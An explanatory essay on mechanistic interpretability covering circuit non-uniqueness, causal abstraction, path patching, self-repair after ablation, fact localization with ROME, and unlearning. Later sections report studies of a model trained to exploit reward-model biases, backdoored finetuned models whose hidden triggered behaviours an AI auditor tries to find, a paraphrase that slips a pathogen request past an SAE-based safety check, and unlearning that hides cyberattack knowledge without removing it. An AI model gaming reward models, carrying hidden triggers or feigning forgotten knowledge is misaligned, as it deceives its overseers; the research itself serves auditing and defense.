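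These results show that an explanation can pass the tests without being the only one that does. They don't show that the network has no definite way of working, since we know its arithmetic exactly. Two subgraphs that differ by one connection count as two circuits, so the 85 circuits are not 85 unrelated designs. And because each circuit only had to work alone, the full network may never use some of them, like the circuit that Drori's algorithm found for a nonsense task. A better test would eliminate circuits that the full network doesn't use.

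In other cases, the network may really be redundant. For example, if an output is the maximum of two equal units, an account that names only one of them is incomplete. Picking the simplest explanation wouldn't help there, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that it helps much in general, since it would be odd to reject an entirely different account of a network because it involves one more neuron.

They acknowledge that toy networks differ drastically from language models, but say that anyone who thinks the problem disappears at scale should show why. That seems fair. For now, researchers who find a circuit in a large model have good reason to call it "a circuit" rather than "the circuit".

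### When the map does the work

The second strategy in those experiments is a simple case of causal abstraction, the most developed theory of what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. Suppose the proposed algorithm for the Dallas prompt looks up the city's state and then that state's capital. If someone runs the algorithm on Dallas but replaces Texas with California, the state it would find for Oakland, the output is "Sacramento". To test whether a network works this way, researchers patch only the activations that supposedly hold the state and see whether the network's answer changes to match the algorithm's. They repeat this for many pairs of prompts. The share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm agree is the interchange intervention accuracy.

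The state might be spread over many neurons, so researchers first apply an alignment map. This is a reversible function φ that rewrites the activation vector h as a new list of numbers:

z = φ(h)

They assign some of the numbers in z to the state, swap only those, and convert the result back:

h′ = φ⁻¹(z′)

Usually φ is linear, such as a rotation of the axes. But the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require that, and there is some evidence that networks represent certain things non-linearly.

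Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if φ can be any reversible function. They proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, a suitable φ can then align any network perfectly with any algorithm. One assumption is that different inputs always produce different activations. The activations therefore identify the input, and a flexible enough φ can compute the algorithm's state from them, much as a lookup table would. The inverse of φ can then return activations that make the network produce the algorithm's output. The researcher then credits the network with a calculation that φ performed.

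Their experiments show that this can happen in practice. With flexible maps, language models with random weights reached 100% accuracy on the indirect object task, so they appeared to implement the algorithm perfectly despite having learned nothing. The smallest trained Pythia models also matched the algorithm, although they can't do the task.

More encouragingly, simpler maps were enough for a perfect match as training went on. Training evidently changes something that the accuracy score alone doesn't measure, and the simplicity of the map could be part of the evidence. But Sutter and colleagues say there is no principled way to decide how much complexity to accept for a given gain in accuracy.

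Researchers can avoid the problem by allowing only linear maps, but they then assume that the network represents the algorithm's variables as directions or sets of directions. The claim about mechanism then depends on an unsettled claim about features. Even a strict map doesn't guarantee a unique answer. Méloux and colleagues matched their formulas directly to groups of neurons and still found 159 perfect matches.

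### Explaining a stand-in

The rival accounts discussed so far describe the network itself. In much current work, researchers instead replace parts of the model with SAEs or transcoders (networks trained to imitate an MLP layer using sparse features) and infer the mechanism from this substitute.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether such readings hold when the wording changes. In their opening example, a sentence about growing a pathogen activates features related to "culture" in the biological sense. After a small paraphrase, the main features relate to workplace culture, and a safety auditor who relied on them would let a dangerous request through.

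They searched for damaging paraphrases in five families of open models and compared the 20 strongest features before and after the change in wording. In GPT-2's SAEs, an average of roughly 11 of the 20 remained after the worst single-word replacement they found, and about 5 remained after the worst full paraphrase. In GPT-2's transcoders, roughly 18 and 14 remained.

Some of this instability comes from the model itself. GPT-2 changed its next-word prediction for 21% of the single-word replacements, and a dictionary synonym can easily change a sentence's meaning. Ladner and Althoff therefore also measured how far the substitute departs from the part it replaces. They used formal verification, which proves a limit on this gap for every point in a region instead of testing a sample, and obtained the first such guarantees for language models. In GPT-2, the gap was substantial in every layer and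 generally grew in the later ones. Retraining one SAE with verification in mind cut the proven limit by about 90%, and the new SAE used fewer features. Even then, they could prove that only two or three of the top 20 features would survive every change in the region.

The guarantees cover one layer at a time, on small regions around particular sentences, and the method can't yet verify a whole model. But the result means that a researcher who bases a claim about mechanism on a substitute also has to show that the substitute and the model still agree on the inputs that matter.

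### Verbs on the causal ladder

A researcher can respect all these limits in an experiment and lose them again when writing it up. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, compared the wording of claims with the evidence for them. They used the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder, in which each rung requires stronger evidence than the one below:

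| Rung | Question | Typical methods | Typical wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Does A go with B? | Probing | "predicts", "correlates with" |
| Intervention | Does changing A change B? | Ablation, activation patching, steering | "mediates", "is sufficient for" |
| Counterfactual | For this input, would changing A have changed B? | Tests of necessity, proofs of uniqueness | "encodes", "computes", "stores", "the circuit" |

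Suppose a probe can predict from one layer's activations whether a model will refuse a harmful request, and changing those activations makes the model refuse. The researcher has found something that controls refusal under the conditions tested, but hasn't shown that it is *the* refusal mechanism, or that changing the activations will still make the model refuse when someone tries a new kind of jailbreak.

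In a pilot study of 50 papers, 53.5% of the claims used wording from a higher rung than the method could support. Most of these were one rung too high, typically because a paper described the result of a patching experiment as showing what a component "encodes". Abstracts were no worse than the rest of the papers, so lack of space doesn't explain the overstatement.

The figure is uncertain. A language model did the main annotation, with some human checking, and when seven models classified the same claims separately, the share they judged too strong ranged from 34% to 66%. The coding rules treated "may encode" as "encodes". The figure drops to 47% if one excuses stock phrases such as "the circuit", which may mean only "the circuit we found". The coding rules also put "encodes" on the top rung, which is debatable because the checklist that Joshi and colleagues offer to other researchers gives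 "X encodes Y" as an example of a claim about association. If Joshi and colleagues use the verb in two ways, other researchers surely do too. They say that the study measures how readers could misread the papers, not whether the findings are wrong.

The top rung also combines questions about what would have happened with the question of whether an explanation is unique. Many questions of the first kind are easy to answer for a neural network, because a researcher can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed, while a doctor can't both treat a patient and leave the same patient untreated. Uniqueness is much harder to establish, because it requires ruling out alternatives that nobody may have thought of.

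### Random networks and silenced brains

Better wording won't reveal whether a finding is spurious. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis that didn't correct for thousands of comparisons found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The AI equivalent is a method that finds an explanation in a network with random weights, as happened with SAEs and with Sutter and colleagues' flexible maps.

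The proposed remedy is to run the same analysis on randomized copies of the network and count how often they give a result as strong as the real one. Twenty copies are enough for a basic test. If the trained network gives a stronger result than all of them, the chance of that happening by luck is 1 in 21, just under the conventional 5%. Researchers can also randomize a single block or rotate the activations. None of this requires retraining, so it takes less compute than it might seem.

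Such a test can show that a finding depends on what the network learned, but not that it is the only explanation. *The Dead Salmons* treats the possibility of other explanations as the deeper problem. It recommends that researchers say which questions an explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation they considered, and how they measured error. If several explanations do equally well, researchers should report all of them. People who believe that each network has one true algorithm may be right, but they still need evidence that singles it out.

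*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* proposes getting that evidence through a series of questions that researchers revisit as results come in: whether they are looking at the right kind of part, whether the network uses the information found there, what the part does with it, how the parts depend on one another, and what stays the same across conditions. All the answers depend on how the network is measured. On the last question, the paper cites work in which a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly constant across training and model size while its components changed. If that holds widely, researchers might agree on an abstract account of a mechanism even where the list of parts is not unique.

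Ablation most often leaves the middle questions open. When neuroscientists suddenly silence a certain region of a zebra finch's brain, they disrupt its song at once, but if they permanently destroy the region, the bird recovers its song. The sudden silencing also disturbs downstream circuits, so it gives a misleading picture of what the region does. In language models, backup heads can cause the opposite problem by hiding the effect of an ablation.

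Combining experiments can better distinguish between possible mechanisms. Before a mouse makes a planned movement, neurons in both halves of a motor area show preparatory activity. Each half might maintain this activity independently, the two might back each other up, or each might need the other. When researchers briefly silenced one half, its activity soon returned to normal, but when they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the mouse had to move. Either half can therefore maintain the activity and restore it in the other.

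Researchers could try the same approach on the XOR network by ablating, alone and in combination, neurons that appear in only some of the 85 circuits. That would probably eliminate many of the 45,543 readings. If several remained because the network computes XOR more than once, the correct account of its mechanism would have to include them all.

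## Pathway: does information travel along a route?

Biologists often know a pathway long before they know the mechanisms behind it. Cells break down the sugar glucose through a series of reactions called glycolysis. According to a textbook that Ross quotes, biochemists had discovered the whole pathway by the 1930s, though they still don't fully understand how any single enzyme works. Ross uses such cases to identify four marks of a pathway:

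1. **A fixed sequence.** The cell converts glucose into glucose-6-phosphate, then into fructose-6-phosphate, then into fructose-1,6-bisphosphate. It can't skip a step or change the order.
2. **Flow.** Something passes from each step to the next, and biochemists can tag it and follow it.
3. **Little detail.** A diagram of glycolysis omits the enzymes and temperatures that control the reactions, much as a road map omits traffic lights.
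4. **Connection.** The diagram shows that one substance leads to another, without showing how.

Ross argues that flow is a physical feature of these systems, not just a metaphor. If an inherited disorder blocks a metabolic pathway, material builds up before the blockage, and doctors may treat the patient by diverting the material along a bypass.

Ross concludes that pathways and mechanisms are different kinds of causal structure. Glennan (2025), in *On Mechanisms, Pathways, and their Models*, replies that only the first mark, the sequence of causal steps, is a feature of the world. Tracking a flow, leaving out detail and emphasizing connection are things people do when they describe a pathway. Glennan also thinks "pathway" can mean either a lasting network along which things could travel, such as blood vessels or railway tracks, or a journey, such as the conversion of cholesterol into a steroid.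 A journey is a process, and Glennan counts it as a kind of mechanism, but a network isn't one because nothing happens in it until something travels along it.

This distinction is useful for transformers because diagrams of both kinds use boxes and arrows. A network's weights are like a rail map in that they determine which connections are available, while its activations on one prompt are more like a journey.

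### Paths through a running sum

Since each part of a transformer adds its output to the residual stream, researchers can rewrite the whole calculation as a sum over paths. Suppose the network has only two parts, f and g, and both are linear. Then

output = x + f(x) + g(x + f(x)) = x + f(x) + g(x) + g(f(x))

The four terms are the four routes from input to output: past both parts, through f only, through g only, and through both. Each additional part doubles the number of routes. A model with 32 layers has 64 attention and MLP parts, which gives about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ routes. Real parts aren't linear, so the expansion is exact only if researchers hold some things fixed. Elhage and colleagues did this for small transformers made only of attention layers, by treating the attention patterns as fixed.

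Path patching tests one of these routes. Wang and colleagues used it to trace the circuit that completes sentences about Mary and John:

1. They ran the network on the original sentence and on a changed one, and saved what every head produced.
2. They ran the original again, but gave one head (the sender) its output from the changed sentence and held the other heads at their original outputs. They recorded what a later part (the receiver) then computed.
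3. They ran the original a last time with the receiver set to the recorded value, and measured how far the network's preference for the right name had moved.

Holding the other heads fixed excludes any route through them. But the MLPs can still change, so a "direct" path between two heads may run through several MLPs. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) presents path patching as a general formalism for claims about which parts of a network are responsible for a behaviour. *The Same But Different* (2024), which compares models trained in different languages, calls path patching the field's most widely accepted technique, but notes that by itself it only identifies important heads.

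The word "pathway" suggests that something is carried along in a fixed order and that blocking one step stops it. The order is partly guaranteed, because a transformer's layers run in one direction. The rest is less certain. In glycolysis, atoms leave one molecule and end up in the next. A transformer layer reads from the residual stream without removing anything, so nothing builds up behind a blocked step. The connotation therefore becomes a proposition that experiments can refute: *ablating any one step of the route removes most of the effect, and the rest of the network doesn't make up the loss.*

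### From Dallas to Austin

The best-known route in a language model runs from Dallas to Texas to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues found it with a method described in a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025). The method produces an attribution graph, which its developers say shows "the flow of information" from prompt to output.

They first train a cross-layer transcoder to imitate the model's MLPs. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the imitated MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. Replacing the MLPs with these features gives a "replacement model". Ameisen and colleagues' largest replacement model for an 18-layer test model chose the same next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts, though they had left out the easiest ones.

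They then correct the replacement for one particular prompt by adding an error term wherever it differs from the original, and by copying the original's attention patterns and the factors it uses to rescale its activations. The corrected version gives exactly the original's output on that prompt. The error terms guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the two work in the same way.

The graph has a node for every active feature, input token, error term and likely output. The strength of the connection from feature s to feature t is

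(activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

and the total input to a feature is the sum of its incoming connections. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so an algorithm removes those with little influence on the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth and the share of the behaviour explained by about 20%. The researchers then group features with similar meanings by hand.

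Error nodes in the graph have outgoing connections but no incoming ones, so nobody can trace a route back past them. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude a malware request with scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The graph also doesn't show why the attention heads attended to particular words, though it shows what they moved between words. Ameisen and colleagues say this omission makes the graphs "essentially useless" in many cases.

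For the Dallas prompt, the graph has "Dallas" features promoting "Texas" features, and features for the word "capital" promoting a group labelled "say a capital". "Texas" and "say a capital" both promote "say Austin". To check this in Claude itself, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed one group at a time:

- Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital", and Claude named other state capitals.
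- Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left "Texas" largely unchanged.
- Suppressing "say a capital" made Claude give an answer that wasn't a capital.

This result and the swap that turned "Austin" into "Sacramento" are strong evidence that Claude represents the state and that the representation influences its answer. They are weaker evidence that the answer depends on that route, because the researchers suppressed features by setting them to a *negative* multiple of their normal activation, which pushes against the answer as well as blocking the step. Setting them to zero would be a fairer test of what happens when the route is blocked.

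This matters because an intervention can succeed on a minor route, as another of their experiments shows. They studied a model trained to indulge the known biases of a reward model (a program that scores answers during training), including a liking for chocolate in recipes. Asked for the best ingredient for soup, it answered "Chocolate". In the graph, the route through the features for these biases was quite weak, and several routes that bypassed them were stronger. Yet pushing the bias features to negative values changed the answer to "vegetables".

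The Dallas graph also has routes that skip steps. Some "Dallas" features promote "Austin" directly, and "Texas" features promote it without going through "say Austin". Lindsey and colleagues write that parallel mechanisms are "the rule, not the exception". When they asked the model which sport Michael Jordan plays, for example, one route to "basketball" depended on features for Jordan and another on the word "sport".

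The number of steps in a route depends partly on the tool. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders gave a route with seven consecutive steps that all represented Copenhagen. A cross-layer transcoder merged these steps into features in the first layer. This made the route easier to read but hid a chain in which "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforced each other. If the original model contains this chain, the shorter route misrepresents the model.

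Long routes are also less reliable. Ameisen and colleagues made the same small changes in the original model and the corrected replacement. One layer later, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even those capture only a small fraction of what the model does. So the Dallas route shows that a model can reason in two steps internally, but not how often models do so.

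### What happens when a step is blocked

Researchers can test blocking directly on the circuit for "Mary" and "John", which has three name movers and eight backup heads. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed all three name movers from GPT-2 small. The network's preference for the right name fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution roughly tripled. When the researchers also held the backups at their usual outputs, the preference fell by a further 0.57, for a total drop of 0.85. The backups' response had therefore made up for about two thirds of the loss.

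This is why ablating one part can understate its role. The experiment measures

drop in output = contribution lost − compensation by other parts

and a part that matters a great deal can produce a small drop if the last term is large. With the max(a, b) example from earlier, the drop is zero.

Gong and colleagues proved that a completely dormant backup can be indistinguishable from a useless part when researchers only measure each part separately while the main route is working. In GPT-2, the best score based on such measurements ranked a backup head above another head 66.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Measuring how much more each head mattered after the name movers were removed raised this to 94.1%.

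McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, showed that compensation also occurs outside GPT-2. They studied a version of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model, with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers, on 1,209 prompts about facts. For each layer, they compared the direct effect with the total effect. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the score of the most likely next word. The total effect is how far that score falls when researchers ablate the layer and let everything after it respond. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though one would expect it to be at least as large, since ablation can also disrupt later layers.

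In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more. Late MLP layers, which usually lower the score of the most likely word, also lowered it less. For ablations in the middle layers, the two responses together made up for about 70% of the drop in that score. Wang and colleagues had suspected that backup heads came from dropout, which trains a network to cope with missing units, but this Chinchilla model was trained without it. McGrath and colleagues offer the conjecture that training itself may occasionally break parts of a network, which would reward redundancy.

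Compensation also occurs on ordinary text. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) ablated single attention heads in Pythia-1B across a million tokens of its training data. The model partly compensated for the loss of many heads in the later layers, but ablating them still had a small, noticeable effect.

### Detours and brakes

The name "Hydra effect", after the monster that grows new heads, suggests that the network reacts to damage by opening another route. A simpler possibility is that some parts normally suppress the main route's output, and suppress it less when that output is weaker. *Copy Suppression* (2023) found that two heads that normally lower the correct name's score account for 39% of the compensation after the name movers are ablated.

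Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general works like this. They asked four models, from the Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families, whether statements were true. In each model, one or two MLP neurons carried more than half of the total effect on the answer. Ahmad and colleagues changed these neurons' signal in steps, from its normal value (λ = 1) through neutral (λ = 0) to its value for the opposite answer (λ = −1), and measured how much later parts contributed to the right answer. A backup that switches on in an emergency should do nothing until the signal falls below some level. Instead, the contributions roughly followed a straight line:

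contribution = baseline + γ × λ

Of the 81 later parts tested, 52 had a reliably negative γ, meaning they helped more as the main signal weakened, and 16 had a positive one. Lines fitted at three values of λ also predicted the contributions at values in between. On this account, the same parts do the same calculation on a different input, and the network has no special response to the weakened signal.

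This explanation fits GPT-2 better than the word "dormant" does. In Gong and colleagues' experiment, the backup heads together already contributed 0.57 to the right name before anyone removed the name movers. Ahmad and colleagues also found that seven of the ten heads they could test in that circuit follow the straight-line rule, all with a negative γ. But their main evidence comes from one task, and they chose the 81 parts for outputs that favour or suppress words related to truth and falsity, so other kinds of compensation could work differently.

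### Does it hold in larger and newer models?

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, found that compensation shrinks with size. They gave six Pythia models sentences like the one about Mary and John and ablated the heads that retrieve the right name. To make the damage comparable, they estimated what happens in each model when the lost direct contribution is exactly 0.5:

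| Model | Contribution lost | Made up by the rest of the network | Drop in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 0.5 | about 0.55 | none (a rise of about 0.05) |
| Pythia 12B | 0.5 | about 0.12 | about 0.38 |

Ablation would suggest that these heads do nothing in the smallest model and a lot in the largest, though the lost contribution is the same. Part of the reason is that the largest model has less suppression that can weaken in response. Heads that suppress the right name reduce the preference for it by about 25% of its final value in the smallest model, but only 5% in the largest. The other attention heads also respond less to the ablation in the largest model.

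The same trend appeared in a second family of models, OPT. But the trend concerns only one task, and size can't be the only factor, since McGrath and colleagues found strong compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model when they ablated whole layers on factual prompts. Gong and colleagues tested eight models besides GPT-2 on repeated sequences. In all eight, adding the backups they had identified improved the circuit more than adding random heads did. Adding the backups was better than adding more heads of the type already in the circuit in only five of the models.

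Compensation therefore extends well beyond GPT-2, but its strength varies too much to correct for with a single factor. None of these experiments used a leading 2026 model, so it would be risky to assume either that such models compensate as GPT-2 does or that they do not compensate.

### Deleting whole layers

Earlier work on image classifiers with residual streams, which McGrath and colleagues summarize, found that these networks behave more like a collection of shallower networks than a single chain of steps. The routes that matter most are short, and layers often don't depend on one another. If a transformer were a single chain, by contrast, deleting any layer should break it.

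A small drop after deleting a layer could simply mean that the deletion was a small change. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) controlled for this in a vision model that combines attention with another design. It compared each deletion with a disturbance of the same size at the same place, but unrelated to what the deleted block computed. The compensation depended on the block's content, not on the size of the change.

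Removing layers one at a time can also overstate what they do. *Accordion* (2026) describes a language model that can run some of its layers a second time. The researchers removed the second-pass contributions of three layers, first separately and then together. In four of eight comparisons, the three separate losses added up to between three and seven times the joint loss. In the other four, the sum and the joint loss were nearly equal. Backups produce the opposite pattern. Removing GPT-2's name movers together with their backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the separate removals added together. Researchers can't distinguish these cases by removing one step at a time, so they also need to remove steps in combination.

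## Localizability: is knowledge or behaviour stored in a place?

Neurologists were inferring the functions of brain regions from damage long before anyone ablated a neural network. In 1861 Paul Broca described a patient called Leborgne, who could say little except "tan", although he seemed as intelligent as ever and his speech organs weren't paralysed. The autopsy revealed damage to one fold of the left frontal lobe. As *Jackson's Parrot* recounts, Broca inferred that this fold, which neurologists still call Broca's area, was the seat of "the faculty of articulated language".

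Researchers who locate speech by studying brain damage infer from "damage here abolishes speech" that "speech happens here". The neuropathologist Constantin von Monakow objected that a symptom is different from the loss of a function. *One hundred years of neuropsychology* (Frisch and Métraux, 2025) illustrates this with a stroke patient who has trouble naming things. The areas needed for naming may be healthy but cut off from one another. In a 1925 lecture, the neurologist Kurt Goldstein added that symptoms also depend on how the doctor tests for them. He filmed a patient with damage to the cerebellum trying to point repeatedly at the same spot with his eyes closed. The patient's right hand drifted to the right, but it drifted to the left when he also lifted his left arm.

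The speech problems attributed to damage in Broca's area may themselves result from disconnection. Lorca-Puls, Gajardo-Vidal and colleagues (2021), in *Reply*, defend a study of 134 stroke patients with damage to the left frontal lobe, who described a picture aloud. Damage to nearby white matter, the fibres that connect brain areas, helped to explain how well the patients spoke in the long term, but damage to Broca's area didn't.

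Neuropsychologists have a stricter test called double dissociation. For example, they look for one injury that impairs speaking but not understanding, and another that does the reverse. This rules out one ability just being more fragile than the other. But according to *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited*, the test is traditionally thought to be valid only if the mind is modular, which critics dispute.

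### The Donkey Kong transistor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried the methods of neuroscience on a machine that engineers understand completely. They used a simulation of the Atari video game system's processor, which has 3,510 transistors, and treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as its behaviours. They disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether each game would still start. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Disabling any of the remaining 385 stopped one or two of the games. If a brain gave a similar result, researchers could easily mistake it for the discovery of an area dedicated to Donkey Kong.

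Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading", because the transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding binary digits, that aren't specific to any game. The measurements correctly showed that Donkey Kong needs those transistors, but it was a mistake to conclude that they are specific to Donkey Kong because the other two games tested ran without them. If a transistor serves an operation that Donkey Kong happens to use and the other two don't, a fourth game could need it too. Testing for double dissociation wouldn't have caught the error, because one transistor whose loss stops only Donkey Kong and another whose loss stops only Space Invaders would pass the test.

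Jonas and Kording think their lesions would have been more informative if the processor had been repeating a single arithmetic operation. Interpretability researchers can get closer to this by comparing prompts that differ in one respect, such as the Dallas and Oakland questions.

The comparison with a chip may be too pessimistic. In *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, the neuroscientist vigji points out that engineers deliberately kept transistors independent of the software that runs on them. Training, by contrast, adjusts a whole network at once to improve its performance, so single units may come to track things in the world, as curve detectors do. This is a guess, but it fits the evidence that many neurons have identifiable functions. It doesn't make the inference sound, because a neuron can have a clear function and still serve many tasks that nobody tested.

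Lesions can also mislead in a network that nobody designed by hand. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, used an evolutionary algorithm to produce a small network that plays Space Invaders. It scored 337 on average, against 148 for random play. Removing one neuron, number 0, hardly affected the score. Yet cutting that neuron's connection to itself did more damage than any other single lesion, even though removing the neuron also removes the connection. This is probably because the neuron uses the connection to inhibit itself, and without that inhibition it disrupts play more than its absence does.

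Fakhar and Hilgetag then removed parts in many random combinations and gave each part its average effect:

value of a part = average of (score with the part − score without it), over 1,000 random orders of removal

This average, an estimate of the Shapley value from game theory, ranked neuron 0 first. In the earlier example of y = max(a, b), it would give each unit half the credit, whereas single ablations give neither unit any. It is a much better measure of how much a part matters, but it doesn't show what the part does.

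### Tracing a fact

Early work on facts in language models relied on similar inferences. Damai Dai and colleagues (2022) linked individual facts to particular MLP neurons, which they called "knowledge neurons". To check a location, they turned those neurons' activations up or down, and the model expressed the fact more or less strongly. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, note that many researchers have validated locations this way. Such a check doesn't show whether the same change elsewhere in the model would have had the same effect.

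Kevin Meng and colleagues, also in 2022, introduced a method called causal tracing, which is a form of activation patching. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", it works like this:

1. Run the model normally and save its activations. In the example that Hase and colleagues give, "Seattle" gets a probability of 92.3%.
2. Add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" and run the model again. The probability falls to 0.1%.
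3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the saved activations at one token and a few neighbouring layers, and see how much of the probability returns.

The result is a fraction:

tracing effect = (probability after restoring − noisy probability) / (normal probability − noisy probability)

A value of 1 means that restoring those activations fully recovered the answer. On average, the MLP effects were largest in the early to middle layers, at the last token of the subject.

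Meng and colleagues therefore chose those layers for ROME, their method of editing facts. ROME treats the second matrix of an MLP, W, as a memory that turns a "key" into a "value". The key k is the list of neuron activations at the end of "The Space Needle", and the value is what the MLP adds to the residual stream. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME finds a value v that makes the model answer "Paris" and changes the matrix so that k produces it. In simplified form, the new matrix is

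W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v, and multiplying it by any key perpendicular to k gives the same result as before. The full method also uses statistics about other subjects to limit side effects. When Hase and colleagues used ROME at layer 6 of GPT-J, an open model with 28 layers and 6 billion parameters, it achieved on average 99% of the largest possible increase in the new answer's probability.

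So tracing had pointed to a place, and editing worked there. This looks like good evidence that the model stores facts in those layers.

### Editing works almost everywhere

Hase and colleagues checked whether the two results agree for individual facts as well as on average. They took 652 facts that GPT-J reproduced correctly, edited each one separately at nine layers, and compared each edit's success with the tracing effect at the same layer. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work best at the layers where that fact's tracing effect is large.

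They don't. At layer 6, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative, at −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. Many facts had their largest tracing effects in layers 1–3 or 16–20, outside the range that ROME and its successor MEMIT usually edit. The researchers also calculated how much of the variation in ROME's success each kind of information explains:

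| Information used to predict an edit's success | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Which layer was edited | 94.7% |
| The tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

These figures need some care, because ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for any measure to predict. But the result held for other editing methods and goals, such as erasing or strengthening facts, where success varied more. Across these experiments, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the goal was to make the model give the right answer despite the noise, which closely resembles tracing.

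ROME's success at almost every layer also undermines the original argument, because it means that a successful edit at one layer is no evidence that the fact was stored there.

The residual stream helps explain how this can happen. Suppose that layers 16 to 20 together put the score for "Seattle" 5 points above the score for "Paris". An edit at layer 6 that adds 8 points to "Paris" will put it 3 points ahead, even though the weights that favour "Seattle" are unchanged. In a real model, the effects don't simply add up, because later layers also respond to what earlier ones add. But Hase and colleagues likewise suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that builds up in others. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They find this puzzling, since rearranging a transformer's layers usually breaks it.

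In tracing, restoring an MLP's output may bring back "Seattle" even if the MLP's own weights contain nothing about Seattle, because an MLP can pass on information that an earlier layer retrieved. Testing for storage would require removing the weights, which neither tracing nor editing does.

Hase and colleagues studied two fairly old models and simple facts in short English prompts. Tracing was a poor guide to the layer, but they think it helped with the position in the text. It drew attention to the last token of the subject, where ROME works better, on average, than at other tokens.

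### Finding a behaviour that finetuning added

In the second part of their study of neurons, published in November 2026, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons in open models by what activates them and what they add to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword and similarity searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered the models about as well as trained methods did. Both results are useful, especially since the neurons need no extra training, but neither shows that a neuron stores anything.

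Finetuning, which means training a finished model further on a narrower task, offers a better chance of locating a behaviour. Researchers can compare every neuron before and after, and whatever produces the new behaviour must be among the changes. Shone and Dunlap made this comparison for models with several kinds of trained-in fault, including backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only after a trigger. They conclude that finetuning reuses functions that neurons already had from pretraining. If so, most of the parts that produce the new behaviour existed before finetuning and probably still serve other functions.

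They also tested whether neurons help an auditor find hidden behaviours. According to 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research, they used 68 small add-ons that finetune a model, 58 of which gave it a hidden behaviour. Claude Opus 5.5 audited each of the 58 three times with each of three sets of tools, without knowing what the model's training had been:

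| What the auditor could use | Correct audits |
|---|---|
| The model's outputs | 40% |
| Outputs, plus steering along the directions that finetuning changed most | 61% |
| All of these, plus readouts from neurons | 75% |

One model mentioned Israeli food only if the year was 2027. None of the audit prompts included 2027, so the outputs did not show this behaviour, but the auditor with neuron readouts identified it all three times. Overall, though, the steering tool accounted for more of the improvement than the neuron readouts did.

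Narrow finetuning is probably the easiest case. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that this finetuning strongly biases a model's activations, and that simple tools can reveal its subject from that bias. A behaviour learned gradually from trillions of words may leave no such trace, and no earlier version of the model differs only in that behaviour.

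### Forgetting and hiding

Unlearning is further training meant to make a model lose some of its knowledge, such as how to carry out cyberattacks. It comes close to the missing test of storage. If a method has found and erased the weights that supply the knowledge, the model should show no sign of that knowledge on any kind of test and should be slow to relearn it.

Shone and Dunlap examined 23 unlearned models using WMDP-cyber, a set of 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. In the usual test, a model has to give the letter of the right answer, and 新智元 reports that some of these models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers then removed the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the text of the answers. Fourteen of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

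The methods seem to hide knowledge in two ways. In some models, text about cybersecurity triggers a disruption in the internal calculations. The methods that look most successful on the usual test produce models of this kind. In models trained with gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO or TAR, the right answer seems to form partway through the layers and then get suppressed near the output. These methods also amplified a set of neurons that are active on all text, making them 3 to 50 times as active as before, and up to hundreds of times with TAR.

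Two other unlearning methods, K-FADE and CUT, shifted the model's activations in one general direction on cybersecurity questions. Removing that direction raised the share of questions on which the model ranked the right answer first from 32–47% to 72–84%. In several models, resetting a few dozen of the roughly 460,000 neurons to their earlier state was enough to return some suppressed answers to first place.

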